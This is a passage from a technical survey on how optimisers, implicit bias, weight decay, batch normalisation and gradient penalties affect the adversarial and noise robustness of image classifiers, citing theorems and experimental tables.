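Architecture can change the favoured norm even when the optimiser stays the same. A linear convolutional network computes a linear function of its input, like logistic regression, but builds that function's weights by combining several layers of filters. Faghri and colleagues show that for these networks, gradient descent favours weights with few spatial frequencies. The resulting classifier resists attacks that may alter every frequency component of the input by up to a fixed amount, which is a different guarantee from resistance to L2 perturbations.

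These preferences persist when training uses attacked inputs. Feng and Paudice prove that standard training and L∞ adversarial training of a linear model converge to different directions at any constant step size, provided a linear boundary can separate the perturbed data. Li and colleagues had previously shown this only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension, which nobody uses in practice. Taking larger steps therefore cannot turn plain gradient descent into L∞ adversarial training.

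Adversarial training does not fully remove the L2 preference either. On the two-point dataset with ε = 0.1, its limiting direction is (8, 3) and its L∞ margin is 0.43, only slightly above the 0.42 of plain gradient descent. The maximum is 0.50, which adversarial training reaches when ε is 0.25. The objective requires only that each example tolerate perturbations of size ε, and gradient descent selects by L2 distance among the classifiers that meet this requirement. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect for linear models under various perturbation sets. It reports that implicit bias can significantly affect robustness even when training optimises the robust objective directly, and that the bias can come from either the optimiser or the architecture.

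### Margins in weight space and in input space

For deep networks, the closest counterpart to the theorem of Soudry and colleagues concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, and so are two-layer ones with biases in the hidden layer only. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly with a small enough loss, the direction of its weights tends to a stationary point of this problem:

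minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to a score of at least 1 on every training example

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, called the KKT conditions, but may not be a minimum. The margin here is the one in weight space, which is the smallest training score after scaling the weights to length 1. Robustness depends on the margin in input space. The two margins are the same for a linear model and L2 perturbations, but they differ in a deep network because weights of the same length can produce a steep or a gentle function of the input.

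A small construction shows how far the two margins can diverge. Let the inputs have 100 coordinates, and let there be 100 training examples, each with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Fifty belong to the positive class and fifty to the negative class. Two ReLU networks that give every example a score of exactly 1 are:

- a network with two hidden neurons, one adding up the fifty "positive" coordinates and the other the fifty "negative" ones, with the difference as its output;
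- a network with a hidden neuron for each coordinate, which responds only when the coordinate exceeds 0.5 and has twice the output weight.

An attacker can defeat the two-neuron network by lowering each positive coordinate by 0.01 and raising each negative one by 0.01, or the reverse, because one neuron adds up fifty of these small changes. The whole perturbation has an L2 length of only 0.1. It has little effect on the larger network, where no neuron except the right one comes near its threshold, and an attacker needs a length of at least 0.5. Yet the two-neuron network has a much smaller weight norm, because one neuron can handle fifty examples. With the two layers balanced, its squared norm is about 28, compared with about 447 for the robust network. The fragile network is therefore a far better solution to the problem that gradient flow works toward solving.

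The construction compares two networks but does not show where training would end, a question that several theorems address. Frei and colleagues, and Melamed and colleagues, describe settings in which gradient flow is biased towards stationary points whose input margins are provably below the best achievable. Vardi and colleagues also report convergence to non-robust networks although robust ones exist. Min and Vidal prove a more favourable result for shallow networks on clustered data. They replace the ReLU with a polynomial version, which raises the positive part of the neuron's input to a power, and show that gradient flow then finds networks with a substantial certified margin.

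The changed activation function is probably what matters. If the power is 3, a stray activation of 0.1 contributes only 0.001, so an attacker gains little from spreading a perturbation thinly over many neurons. These results show that gradient descent's preference for small weights helps robustness when the architecture and the data make small weights coincide with wide input margins, which a trainer of an ordinary ReLU network cannot assume.

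### How slowly the margin grows

Even where gradient descent heads for the right boundary, it may take too long to arrive. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed what may be the smallest non-linear case. The data are two numbers, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1. The network has two hidden neurons and fixed output weights:

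f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The best boundary is at 0, which leaves an input margin of 1 on each side. Gradient flow provably converges to this boundary once the loss is low enough for both examples to be classified correctly, and gradient descent provably tends to the same solution. For almost every starting point, the gap between the actual margin and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Because ln(t²) = 2 ln(t), squaring the number of steps only halves the gap.

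After some initial training, each neuron responds to one of the two examples and ignores the other. The boundary then lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The weight and the bias of a neuron change by equal amounts at each step. The updates of the two neurons also become equal in size, so b₂ − b₁ settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights. The boundary can approach 0 only because w₁ − w₂ grows. This difference grows logarithmically because each step is proportional to the loss, which falls exponentially as the weights grow.

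A common initialisation sets the biases to zero and draws the weights at random. The boundary is then at exactly 0 before training begins. If the two weights differ in size, training first pushes the boundary away from the best position, then brings it back at the logarithmic rate. For one range of starting weights, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that after 7/α steps, with α the learning rate, the boundary is always at least

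1 / (25 + 5 ln(1 + 4αt))

away from 0. They also ran 10,000 trials with a learning rate of 0.05. About a quarter learned to classify both points, namely those in which the initial weights had the right signs. In roughly 10% of these successful runs, the constant b₂ − b₁ was at least 1 in size.

In this example, gradient descent can reach a useful margin despite its slow rate, though in practice not a perfect one. With a constant of 1 and the learning rate from the trials, the boundary is still about 0.08 from the centre after a million steps and about 0.04 after a trillion. Getting within 0.01 would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues reasonably call this prohibitive. But after a million steps the margin is already above 90% of the best possible, and it is higher for a less unlucky start.

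They argue that a larger network is very unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics can arise in a part of it. This is plausible, but they do not prove it. Faster algorithms exist for linear models. Scaling the step according to the training loss shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/t, and a method that repeatedly rescales the weights shrinks it even faster. In a non-linear network, such large steps can overshoot and leave ReLU neurons permanently inactive, and it is unclear whether they would preserve the implicit bias that made gradient descent attractive.

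### SGD against adaptive optimisers

Most people who train networks without any defence choose between SGD and an adaptive method, such as Adam or RMSProp. Both adaptive methods reduce to sign gradient descent if they keep no memory of past gradients. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. They trained without weight decay or batch normalisation, limited data augmentation to random flips, and chose the learning rates that gave the best accuracy on clean validation images. The table shows accuracy for three of the datasets, averaged over three runs. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

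| Test images | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| MNIST, L∞ attack, 0.1 | 31.5% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise, variance 0.007 | 68.7% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ attack, 2/255 | 21.3% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ attack, 4/255 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Imagenette, clean | 89.4% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
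| Imagenette, Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 50.2% | 17.7% | 17.2% |
| Imagenette, L∞ attack, 2/255 | 14.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

The three optimisers have almost the same accuracy on clean images but differ widely on perturbed ones. When Ma and colleagues averaged accuracy over one noise level and two attacks for each dataset, SGD led the better of the two adaptive methods by between 3.5 points on SVHN (house numbers) and 16.4 points on Caltech101 (object photographs). An adaptive method was slightly better under the weakest noise on MNIST and Caltech101, and under the weakest L2 attack on CIFAR-100. SGD's lead tends to appear as perturbations grow, which is useful if the goal is for accuracy to decline slowly.

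SGD's lead is more useful against noise than against attacks. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ attack of 4/255 reduces even the SGD network to 0.9% accuracy, whereas adversarially trained networks keep around half their accuracy or more at 8/255. On Imagenette, however, the SGD network is nearly three times as accurate as the others under strong random noise, with no extra computation.

The pattern mostly held when they added batch normalisation or momentum, and in an audio classifier for spoken commands. They also fine-tuned the final layers of a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In this test, SGD was slightly ahead of Adam under strong noise (91.3% to 88.6%), but all three versions fell to about 5% or 6% under the mildest L2 attack. The test is weak evidence about the optimiser because Adam had already trained the layers they left unchanged.

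Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the frequencies in the images. An image can be written as a sum of cosine waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine checkerboard patterns. In natural images, the slow waves carry most of the energy. They removed more than half of the waves from the training images, either the weakest or the finest, and the networks still did well on unmodified test images. A network can therefore fit its training data without learning how to treat these waves, so ordinary training does not fully determine what it does with them.

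To test this, they divided the waves into ten bands and added noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. Noise in higher bands had little effect on networks trained with SGD but often a large effect on those trained with Adam or RMSProp. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were most vulnerable in the upper-middle bands.

A linear regression with two pixels shows how the optimiser can cause this. Suppose that every input is a multiple of (2, 1). The gradient is then also a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent never changes the weights along the perpendicular direction. Sign gradient descent moves along (1, 1), which is 0.6 × (2, 1) plus (−0.2, 0.4), and the second part is perpendicular to the data. That part of each step has no effect on the training loss, but it makes the output sensitive to perturbations in the perpendicular direction.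 If both methods start from zero and the correct output for the input (2, 1) is 5, gradient descent ends at (2, 1) and sign gradient descent at about (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but the second has a larger L2 norm, so an L2 perturbation of a given size can change its output more.

Ma and colleagues carried out this analysis for three frequencies, one of them irrelevant, and found that the loss under L2 attack was always larger for the sign method. In their simulated example, it was 1.146 times as large. This difference seems small next to the gaps between the deep networks, so the linear model supports the direction of the effect but not its size. They also report that an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the input was lower for SGD on all seven datasets. The bound is loose, and on CIFAR-100 it was only about 3% lower even though SGD led by eight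 points.

The same analysis also shows a weakness of SGD. It never changes the weights in irrelevant directions, so they keep their random initial values, and with many such directions the model can be considerably vulnerable. Starting a linear model from zero avoids the problem, but a deep network needs non-zero weights to begin learning. Weight decay would remove the leftover values because it shrinks every weight that the gradient does not maintain. This is one of the better arguments for adding decay to gradient descent, though Ma and colleagues warn that a penalty can also bias the solution.

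Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, earlier compared five optimisers by the area under the robustness curve, divided by the range of ε. A value of 1 would mean perfect accuracy over the whole range. This measure suits a question about perturbations of any size better than accuracy at one ε does. The range differs between tests, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Adagrad is another adaptive method that scales its steps using the whole history of gradients.

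| Training and attack | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | Adagrad | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MNIST, L∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Plain, MNIST, L2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Plain, CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Plain, CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Adversarial, MNIST, L∞ | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial, MNIST, L2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
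| Adversarial, CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Khoury concludes that non-adaptive methods consistently produce more robust models. The table supports this for adversarial training, where SGD with or without momentum leads or ties in all four tests. For plain training it leads in only two of four, and RMSProp has the largest lead in the table. Khoury chose the learning rates that gave the most robust models, while Ma and colleagues chose those that gave the best clean accuracy. Some of the advantage Ma and colleagues found may therefore come from how people usually tune adaptive methods. Neither study settles this, and Khoury trained only one final model for each entry in the table.

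The choice of optimiser in adversarial training can substantially affect accuracy on perturbed inputs. On CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum kept 45% accuracy and RMSProp 34% at the L∞ bound of 8/255 used in training. Khoury proves that the choice should not matter in linear regression with L2 attacks, where the adversarial objective almost always has a single minimum that any reasonable optimiser finds. The result does not extend to deep networks, whose adversarial objectives can have many minima.

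Khoury also constructed an extreme linear case from a dataset by Wilson and colleagues. One feature equals the label, two features are always 1, and the remaining features each belong to a single training example. With fifty examples in each class, the adaptive solution tolerates L∞ perturbations of only about 0.01 on the test examples it classifies correctly, compared with about 0.25 for gradient descent. As the dataset grows, the adaptive solution's tolerance goes to zero, while that of gradient descent stays near 0.25.

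This result depends on the norm. For L1 perturbations, the same formulas give a margin of 3 for the adaptive solution and about 1 for gradient descent, which is the order we would expect from the result of Faghri and colleagues. The adaptive solution is a poor classifier anyway, because it assigns every new example to the positive class. Gradient descent is not ideal either, because it cannot find a classifier that uses only the first feature, which would tolerate L∞ perturbations up to 1. Starting from zero, it can reach only weighted sums of the training examples, and no such sum isolates that feature.

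### The part played by gradient noise

The margin theorems above concern gradient descent on the whole training set, or its continuous idealisation. SGD uses small random batches, and the resulting noise may have its own effect. Comparisons of SGD with Adam cannot isolate this effect, since both use small batches. The frequency-based explanation does not involve noise, since it holds for exact gradients.

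An argument for noise starts from stability. Near a minimum, gradient descent with learning rate α can stay put only if the loss curves less than 2/α in every direction, because otherwise each step overshoots by more than it corrects. SGD has to satisfy a stricter condition. Consider a single weight, and let hᵢ be the curvature of the loss on example i. A step on that example multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αhᵢ, so the average squared distance does not grow only if

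α · mean(hᵢ²) ≤ 2 · mean(hᵢ)

Suppose 1% of the examples have a curvature of 100 and the rest have none. The mean curvature is 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for any learning rate below 2. The mean of the squares is 100, so SGD with one example at a time is stable only at learning rates of 0.02 or less. So at ordinary learning rates, the noise drives SGD away from minima where the loss on a few examples is extremely sensitive to the weights.

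Sensitivity to the weights is connected with sensitivity to the input through the first layer, which multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the product Wx, then the gradient with respect to W has length ‖g‖ · ‖x‖, while the gradient with respect to x has length at most ‖W‖ · ‖g‖. Dividing one by the other gives

‖∇ₓs‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W s‖

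A score that changes little with the first-layer weights W therefore changes little with the input, unless W is large. Chao Ma and Lexing Ying developed this connection between the stability of SGD and input smoothness.

The argument limits how steep the function is at the training images, but does not cover its behaviour farther away, where a large perturbation would take the image. The argument also weakens late in training. With the cross-entropy loss, the curvature at confidently classified images falls towards zero however steep the score is, and practitioners usually lower the learning rate, which relaxes the condition further.

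Part of the effect does not need noise. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/α and then oscillates around that value, so the learning rate α alone keeps training from settling in very sharp minima. Feng and Paudice found a different pattern in adversarial training across several architectures, datasets and attacks. When they measured curvature with the attacked inputs held fixed, it rose at first, then began to oscillate and fell well below 2/α. The 2/α stability limit therefore seems to constrain ordinary training more than adversarial training, at least by the end.

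### Robustness that appears late

Networks sometimes become more robust long after they have fitted the training data. Humayun and colleagues observed this in ordinary training and linked it to the regions of input space where a ReLU network is linear. Late in training, the number of these regions near the data dropped quite suddenly, and accuracy under attack improved at about the same time. The delay resembles grokking, an abrupt improvement long after the training loss has come close to zero.

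Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, ran similar experiments and proposed a theory. They define a network's local complexity as the average density, near the data, of the borders between linear regions. To make the measure stable they add small random noise to the biases and average over it. The result is approximately a sum over neurons:

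local complexity ≈ Σᵢ mean of ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))

Here zᵢ(x) is the input to neuron i before its bias, and ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy threshold at which the neuron switches on. The mean is over inputs and noise, and includes a neuron only where it can affect the output. A neuron adds to the complexity if many inputs lie close to its threshold and its value changes quickly there.

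Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity gives an upper bound on the network's total variation, which measures how much the output changes across the data. They also bound local complexity in terms of the ranks of the weight matrices and the representation cost, which is roughly the smallest weight norm that can produce the function. If training moves a network towards low-rank or low-norm weights, as some work on implicit bias suggests, the network can have fewer borders near the data and its output can become less sensitive to the input. Weight decay would also push the network towards such weights.

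The theory helps explain the late gain in robustness but does not guarantee one. Total variation is an average over the data, but an attacker looks for the worst direction around one image. A network can be nearly constant around most images and still change abruptly near a few. The theory also does not predict when the drop will occur, and the logarithmic growth of margins in the two-neuron network does not explain a sudden change.

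Training for longer therefore does not reliably improve robustness. In the linear case above, it can move the classifier away from the class-mean direction and towards a boundary that depends on only a few images. In adversarial training, it can lead to robust overfitting. Anyone hoping for late gains from plain gradient descent has to measure robustness during training, because the training loss is already near zero when those gains appear.

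## Whether penalties control a deep network's sensitivity to its input

In a deep network, the gradient of the score with respect to the input depends on all the layers together and varies between inputs, so weight decay limits it less directly than in a linear classifier. Shrinking the weights may still make the network less sensitive to its input, but a trainer can also penalise the sensitivity itself.

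### Rescaling with depth

If a ReLU network has no biases or normalisation, shrinking all its weights by the same factor rescales its scores but does not move its decision boundaries. Any robustness gained from weight decay must therefore come from how training proceeds afterwards.

A lemma that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* helps to show what training would have to change. In such a network, any score s equals the dot product of its gradient with the input:

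s = ∇ₓs · x

This also holds when s is the correct class's score minus another class's score. To first order, the L2 distance from x to the boundary between the two classes is then s/‖∇ₓs‖₂. By the lemma, this equals ‖x‖₂ · cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the image, so it does not depend on the scale of the weights. For an image with an L2 norm of 28, a cosine of 0.01 gives a distance of 0.28. Weight decay can increase this distance only if it leads training to a gradient more closely aligned with the image.

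In deep networks, squared L2 decay also loses an advantage it has in linear models, where no amount of it makes the best classifier ignore the input. A simple example is a network with one weight per layer and no nonlinearity, trained on the inputs 1 and −1 with labels +1 and −1 and the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖₂². With one layer, the best weight is positive for every λ. With two layers, the best weights shrink smoothly and reach zero at λ = 0.5. With three layers, they are still slightly above 1 at λ = 0.25 and jump to zero just beyond that. Near zero, the score is a product of three small weights, so setting them to zero raises the loss by less than it reduces the penalty. Strong decay can therefore make a deep network's weights drop abruptly to zero, much as a large ε does in a linear model.

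Weight decay at ordinary strengths makes trained networks less sensitive to their input. A common measure of this sensitivity is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), a LeNet trained on MNIST had a Jacobian norm of 32.9 without regularisation and 4.6 with a standard decay coefficient of 0.0005. Its test accuracy was about 99% in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found smaller effects in larger networks trained with SGD, where decay lowered the norm by half in one and by 38% in another.

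Weight decay reduced the norm more when they used K-FAC, an optimiser that rescales each step by an estimate of the loss's curvature. With K-FAC, decay divided the norm by about three in the first network and nearly six in the second. They prove that in a linear network with suitably standardised inputs, decay under K-FAC approximates a penalty on the squared Jacobian norm.

These measurements are weak evidence of robustness, because halving all the scores also halves the Jacobian. Zhang and colleagues tested no attacks. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* plots the regions a digit classifier assigns to each class, and reports that L2 regularisation smooths their ragged edges without necessarily moving them away from the data.

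### The Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it:

K = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The Lipschitz constant K is the maximum, over all pairs of inputs, of the change in a network's output divided by the change in its input. If K is measured in the L2 norm and the output is the vector of class scores, a perturbation δ can change the difference between two scores by at most √2 · K · ‖δ‖₂. The label therefore cannot change unless the perturbation's L2 norm is at least the correct class's lead over the next-highest class divided by √2 · K. With K = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the guaranteed margin is 0.35. This guarantee doesn't require running an attack or choosing ε in advance, so a small K is useful when the size of the perturbations is unknown.

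Computing K for a deep network is difficult, but there is a simple upper bound. The ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so K is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. Weight decay limits this product. The spectral norm of a matrix cannot exceed its Frobenius norm, so a network with L layers and a total squared weight norm of N satisfies

K ≤ (N/L)^(L/2)

This guarantee holds, but it quickly becomes useless as the network gets deeper. If the layers' squared norms average 16, the bound is 256 for four layers and about 4 billion for sixteen.

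The product of spectral norms is itself loose, and Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, note that the gap can grow exponentially with the number of layers because the bound ignores the activation functions. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of a number:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The slope is never steeper than 1, since only one neuron is active at a time. But the two weight matrices each have spectral norm √2, so the bound is 2. Ten such blocks in a row still have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the bound is 1,024.

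The bound is also loose when one layer stretches a direction that the next layer shrinks. Lowering the product of norms may therefore rule out useful functions that were never steep.

Another way to estimate K is to measure the gradient at each training image and take the maximum. Finlay and colleagues warn that this can greatly underestimate K, because the function may be steepest between the images. This matters more for large perturbations, which move the input further from the training images.

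### What batch normalisation changes

Many deep networks use batch normalisation, which weakens the argument for decay further. For a neuron with weights w, it replaces the weighted sum w·x by

γ · (w·x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of w·x over the current training batch, and γ and β are learned numbers. After training, μ and σ stay fixed.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out what this means for weight decay. Multiplying w by c also multiplies μ and σ by c, so the neuron's output stays the same. Training can make the penalty on w as small as it likes without altering the function that the network computes.

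Decay still affects training because the gradient does depend on the scale of w. If w becomes half as long, the gradient doubles, and each step turns the weight vector four times as far relative to its length. Only the direction of w matters to the output, so the effective learning rate is

α_eff = α / ‖w‖₂²

Without decay, the weights grow and this rate falls towards zero. The gradient is perpendicular to w, because moving along w changes nothing, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. Decay shortens the vector again. If G is the typical length of the gradient when w has length 1, a step adds about α²G²/‖w‖₂² to the squared length, while decay by a fraction λ removes about 2λ‖w‖₂². Setting the two equal gives

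α_eff ≈ √(2λ) / G

So once the length has settled, the fraction λ largely determines how fast the direction changes. Van Laarhoven writes the penalty with a coefficient equal to λ/α. In his printed formula, the effective rate falls as this coefficient rises, but his expression for the weight norm implies that the rate increases with the coefficient, as it does here. The corrected formula also agrees with his experiments, where the best learning rate for SGD was inversely proportional to the coefficient.

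Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-100 with a 32-layer residual network that had batch normalisation on every layer except the last. Weight decay on the last layer alone made little difference to clean accuracy, while decay on the normalised layers gave most of the benefit. They then trained a network without decay and, after every epoch, rescaled each normalised layer's weights to the norm they had in a network trained with decay. Each rescaling left the network's predictions unchanged, but training this way recovered almost all of the accuracy gained from decay. Adding decay on the last layer recovered the rest.

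In normalised layers, weight decay mostly acts as a learning-rate schedule. It may affect robustness by increasing the effective step size, which adds gradient noise and makes the stability condition stricter. The linear argument about rescaled scores applies only to the parts of the network without normalisation.

This may also explain why the WideResNet in the comparison by Galloway and colleagues trained so badly with ten to a hundred times more weight decay. The standard WideResNet uses batch normalisation, and by the formula above, the extra decay would raise its effective learning rate by a factor of roughly three to ten. The training steps could have been too large, in which case the failure would be weak evidence on whether a large network can benefit from stronger regularisation.

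### Batch normalisation and vulnerability

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues went further in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, arguing that normalisation itself makes networks less robust. They trained matching networks with and without it, using no adversarial training, and also tested pre-trained ImageNet models. The VGG networks they tested are plain stacks of convolutional layers. They measured robustness to Gaussian noise and to attacks using PGD or a close variant. The ImageNet figures count a prediction as correct if the right label is among the top five.

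| Data and network | Batch normalisation | Clean | Noise | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | no | 98.0% | 93.0% | 66.7% |
| | yes | 97.9% | 76.6% | 22.9% |
| SVHN, VGG with 8 layers | no | 92.6% | 83.6% | 27.1% |
| | yes | 94.5% | 78.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG with 8 layers | no | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% |
| | yes | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | one layer only | 94.6% | 69% | 20.3% |
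| | yes | 95.9% | 58% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG with 16 layers | no | 90.4% | 60.7% | 32.8% |
| | yes | 91.5% | 65.4% | 22.0% |

Batch normalisation lowers accuracy under attack in every pair, although it usually raises clean accuracy slightly. It also lowers accuracy under noise everywhere except on ImageNet. The results for VGG networks of 11 and 13 layers on CIFAR-10 are similar, with losses of 10 to 12 points under attack.

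The attacks are weaker than their stated bounds suggest, because Galloway and colleagues first standardised the inputs, which enlarged the range of pixel values. On the usual scale, the bounds are about 8/255 for MNIST, 4/255 for SVHN, 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and less than 1/255 for ImageNet. The 52.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore not comparable with the accuracies that adversarially trained networks reach at 8/255. Galloway and colleagues did not intend a formal security evaluation, and paired networks can be compared without one unless normalisation changes how well the attack works. They checked for this on ImageNet by transferring attacks between models, and the networks without normalisation still did better.

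On 19 common types of image corruption, normalisation increased the average error by only about two points. It did the most harm on the four types of noise. In the WideResNet, it improved accuracy by two to five points on images with snow, spatter or altered contrast. Galloway and colleagues suggest that normalisation encourages networks to rely on fine texture, which noise destroys and changes of contrast leave mostly intact.

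One proposed mechanism is that normalisation forces the activations in every batch to the same mean and spread, which discards information about how far apart the original inputs were. An earlier mathematical analysis showed that stacking many normalised layers makes gradients explode, but this explains less about the MNIST network, where a single normalised layer caused a 44-point loss.

The same paper tested weight decay as a substitute. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had conjectured that a network's vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of input values. Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 28 pixels wide to 56, 84 and 112. With suitable L2 weight decay, a linear classifier kept between 96% and 100% of its original accuracy under attack and nearly all its clean accuracy.

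Enlarging an image need not make a linear classifier more vulnerable. If each pixel becomes a block of four copies, the classifier can give each copy a quarter of the original weight. This preserves its scores and the L1 norm of its weights, which determines how far an L∞ attack can shift those scores. But random initial weights differ within a block, and because the data hardly vary there, gradient descent alone would keep those differences. Weight decay removes them, as it does in other directions where the data hardly vary.

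They then applied the decay coefficients from the linear model to the fully connected network. The accuracies are for the same attack as in the MNIST rows above.

| Image width | Batch normalisation | No decay: clean | No decay: attack | Decay: clean | Decay: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | no | 98.2% | 53.2% | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| 56 | yes | 98.2% | 8.6% | 96.2% | 66.2% |
| 84 | no | 98.3% | 47.6% | 97.0% | 87.9% |
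| 84 | yes | 98.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 65.1% |

This is some of the best evidence that weight decay can produce robustness without adversarial training. At a width of 84, it raised accuracy under attack by 40 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points. Starting from the normalised network without decay, adding decay helped more than removing normalisation did. Decay could help this network because only one layer used batch normalisation, and the penalty still limited the others.

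But MNIST digits are easy to separate, and the artificially enlarged images contain redundant pixels on which decay is especially effective. The CIFAR-10 comparisons do not isolate decay in this way. Batch normalisation also does not prevent a network from becoming robust, since adversarial training works well in WideResNets, which normally include it. Galloway and colleagues accept that decay changes the effective learning rate in normalised layers. They think it also affects the scale of the loss, and that this effect persists to a lesser degree because networks seldom normalise every layer.

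### Weight decay and training stability

In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of weight decay on training stability depends on the architecture, although practitioners often credit it with stabilising training. They used full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Without decay, the sharpness rises to the stability limit of 2/α, where α is the learning rate, and oscillates there. An L2 penalty with coefficient λ′ should lower this level only by λ′.

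Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in both types of network tested. In convolutional networks, it also damped the oscillations, but the sharpness still reached about 2/α. In fully connected networks, decay above a critical strength kept the sharpness well below the level that the simple formula predicts. With α = 0.02 and λ′ = 0.02, the sharpness settled near 80 instead of the predicted 99.98.

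They attribute this to decay pulling all the weights towards zero, which can itself reduce the sharpness. This reduction eventually outweighed gradient descent's tendency to increase sharpness in the fully connected networks, but it never did so in the convolutional networks during the initial rise in sharpness. Even at lower sharpness, the loss still went up on some steps while falling overall.

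These results concern changes to the weights, and Saether and colleagues did not perturb any inputs. The first-layer argument about SGD suggests a connection between sensitivity to the weights and sensitivity to the input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) derives a related link between curvature in the weights and the stability of attributions, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. However, stable attributions do not guarantee correct labels under attack. If the link extends to accuracy, the results from Saether and colleagues give more reason to expect a benefit from weight decay in fully connected networks than in the convolutional networks used by most image classifiers.

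### Penalising the input gradient

A more direct approach is to add the network's sensitivity to the training objective. For a small perturbation δ, the loss at the perturbed input is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x)

If the attacker may choose any δ of size up to ε, the largest value of the second term is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Replacing the worst-case loss in adversarial training by this approximation gives

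mean of L(x) + ε · mean of ‖∇ₓL(x)‖\*

where the star denotes the dual norm, which is the L1 norm for L∞ perturbations. Finlay and colleagues also consider adding a penalty on the largest gradient in the batch, as a rough way of limiting the Lipschitz constant.

In a linear classifier, ‖∇ₓL‖\* is the dual norm of w times the probability of the wrong label. The penalty therefore shrinks as the model becomes confident, as it does in adversarial training. But the approximation also lets training satisfy a penalty on the loss gradient simply by making the model more confident. Suppose an example lies 0.5 from the boundary in L2. If w has length 2, the score is 1 and the gradient of the loss has length 0.54. If w is ten times as long, the gradient's length falls to 0.0009, although the boundary has not moved. Finlay and colleagues estimate an image's margin by dividing the increase in loss needed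 for a mistake by the length of the gradient. For a linear example with a score of 5, this estimate would be about twenty times too large.

A gradient penalty measures the slope only in the immediate neighbourhood of x. In a ReLU network, the score can be almost flat at a training image and become steep a short distance away, at the next border between linear regions. Adversarial training with several attack steps avoids this problem at the ε it uses, because it evaluates the loss at the perturbed inputs.

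Until 2019, gradient penalties had not matched adversarial training with several attack steps. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) claimed to close the gap at a fraction of the training time. The obvious implementation requires double backpropagation, which differentiates through the calculation of the gradient, and this is slow for large networks. The paper instead estimates the gradient's size from the difference between two losses. With a small step h in the direction d of a one-step attack, the estimate is

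‖∇ₓL(x)‖\* ≈ [L(x + hd) − L(x)] / h

This was fast enough to train a robust ImageNet model in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

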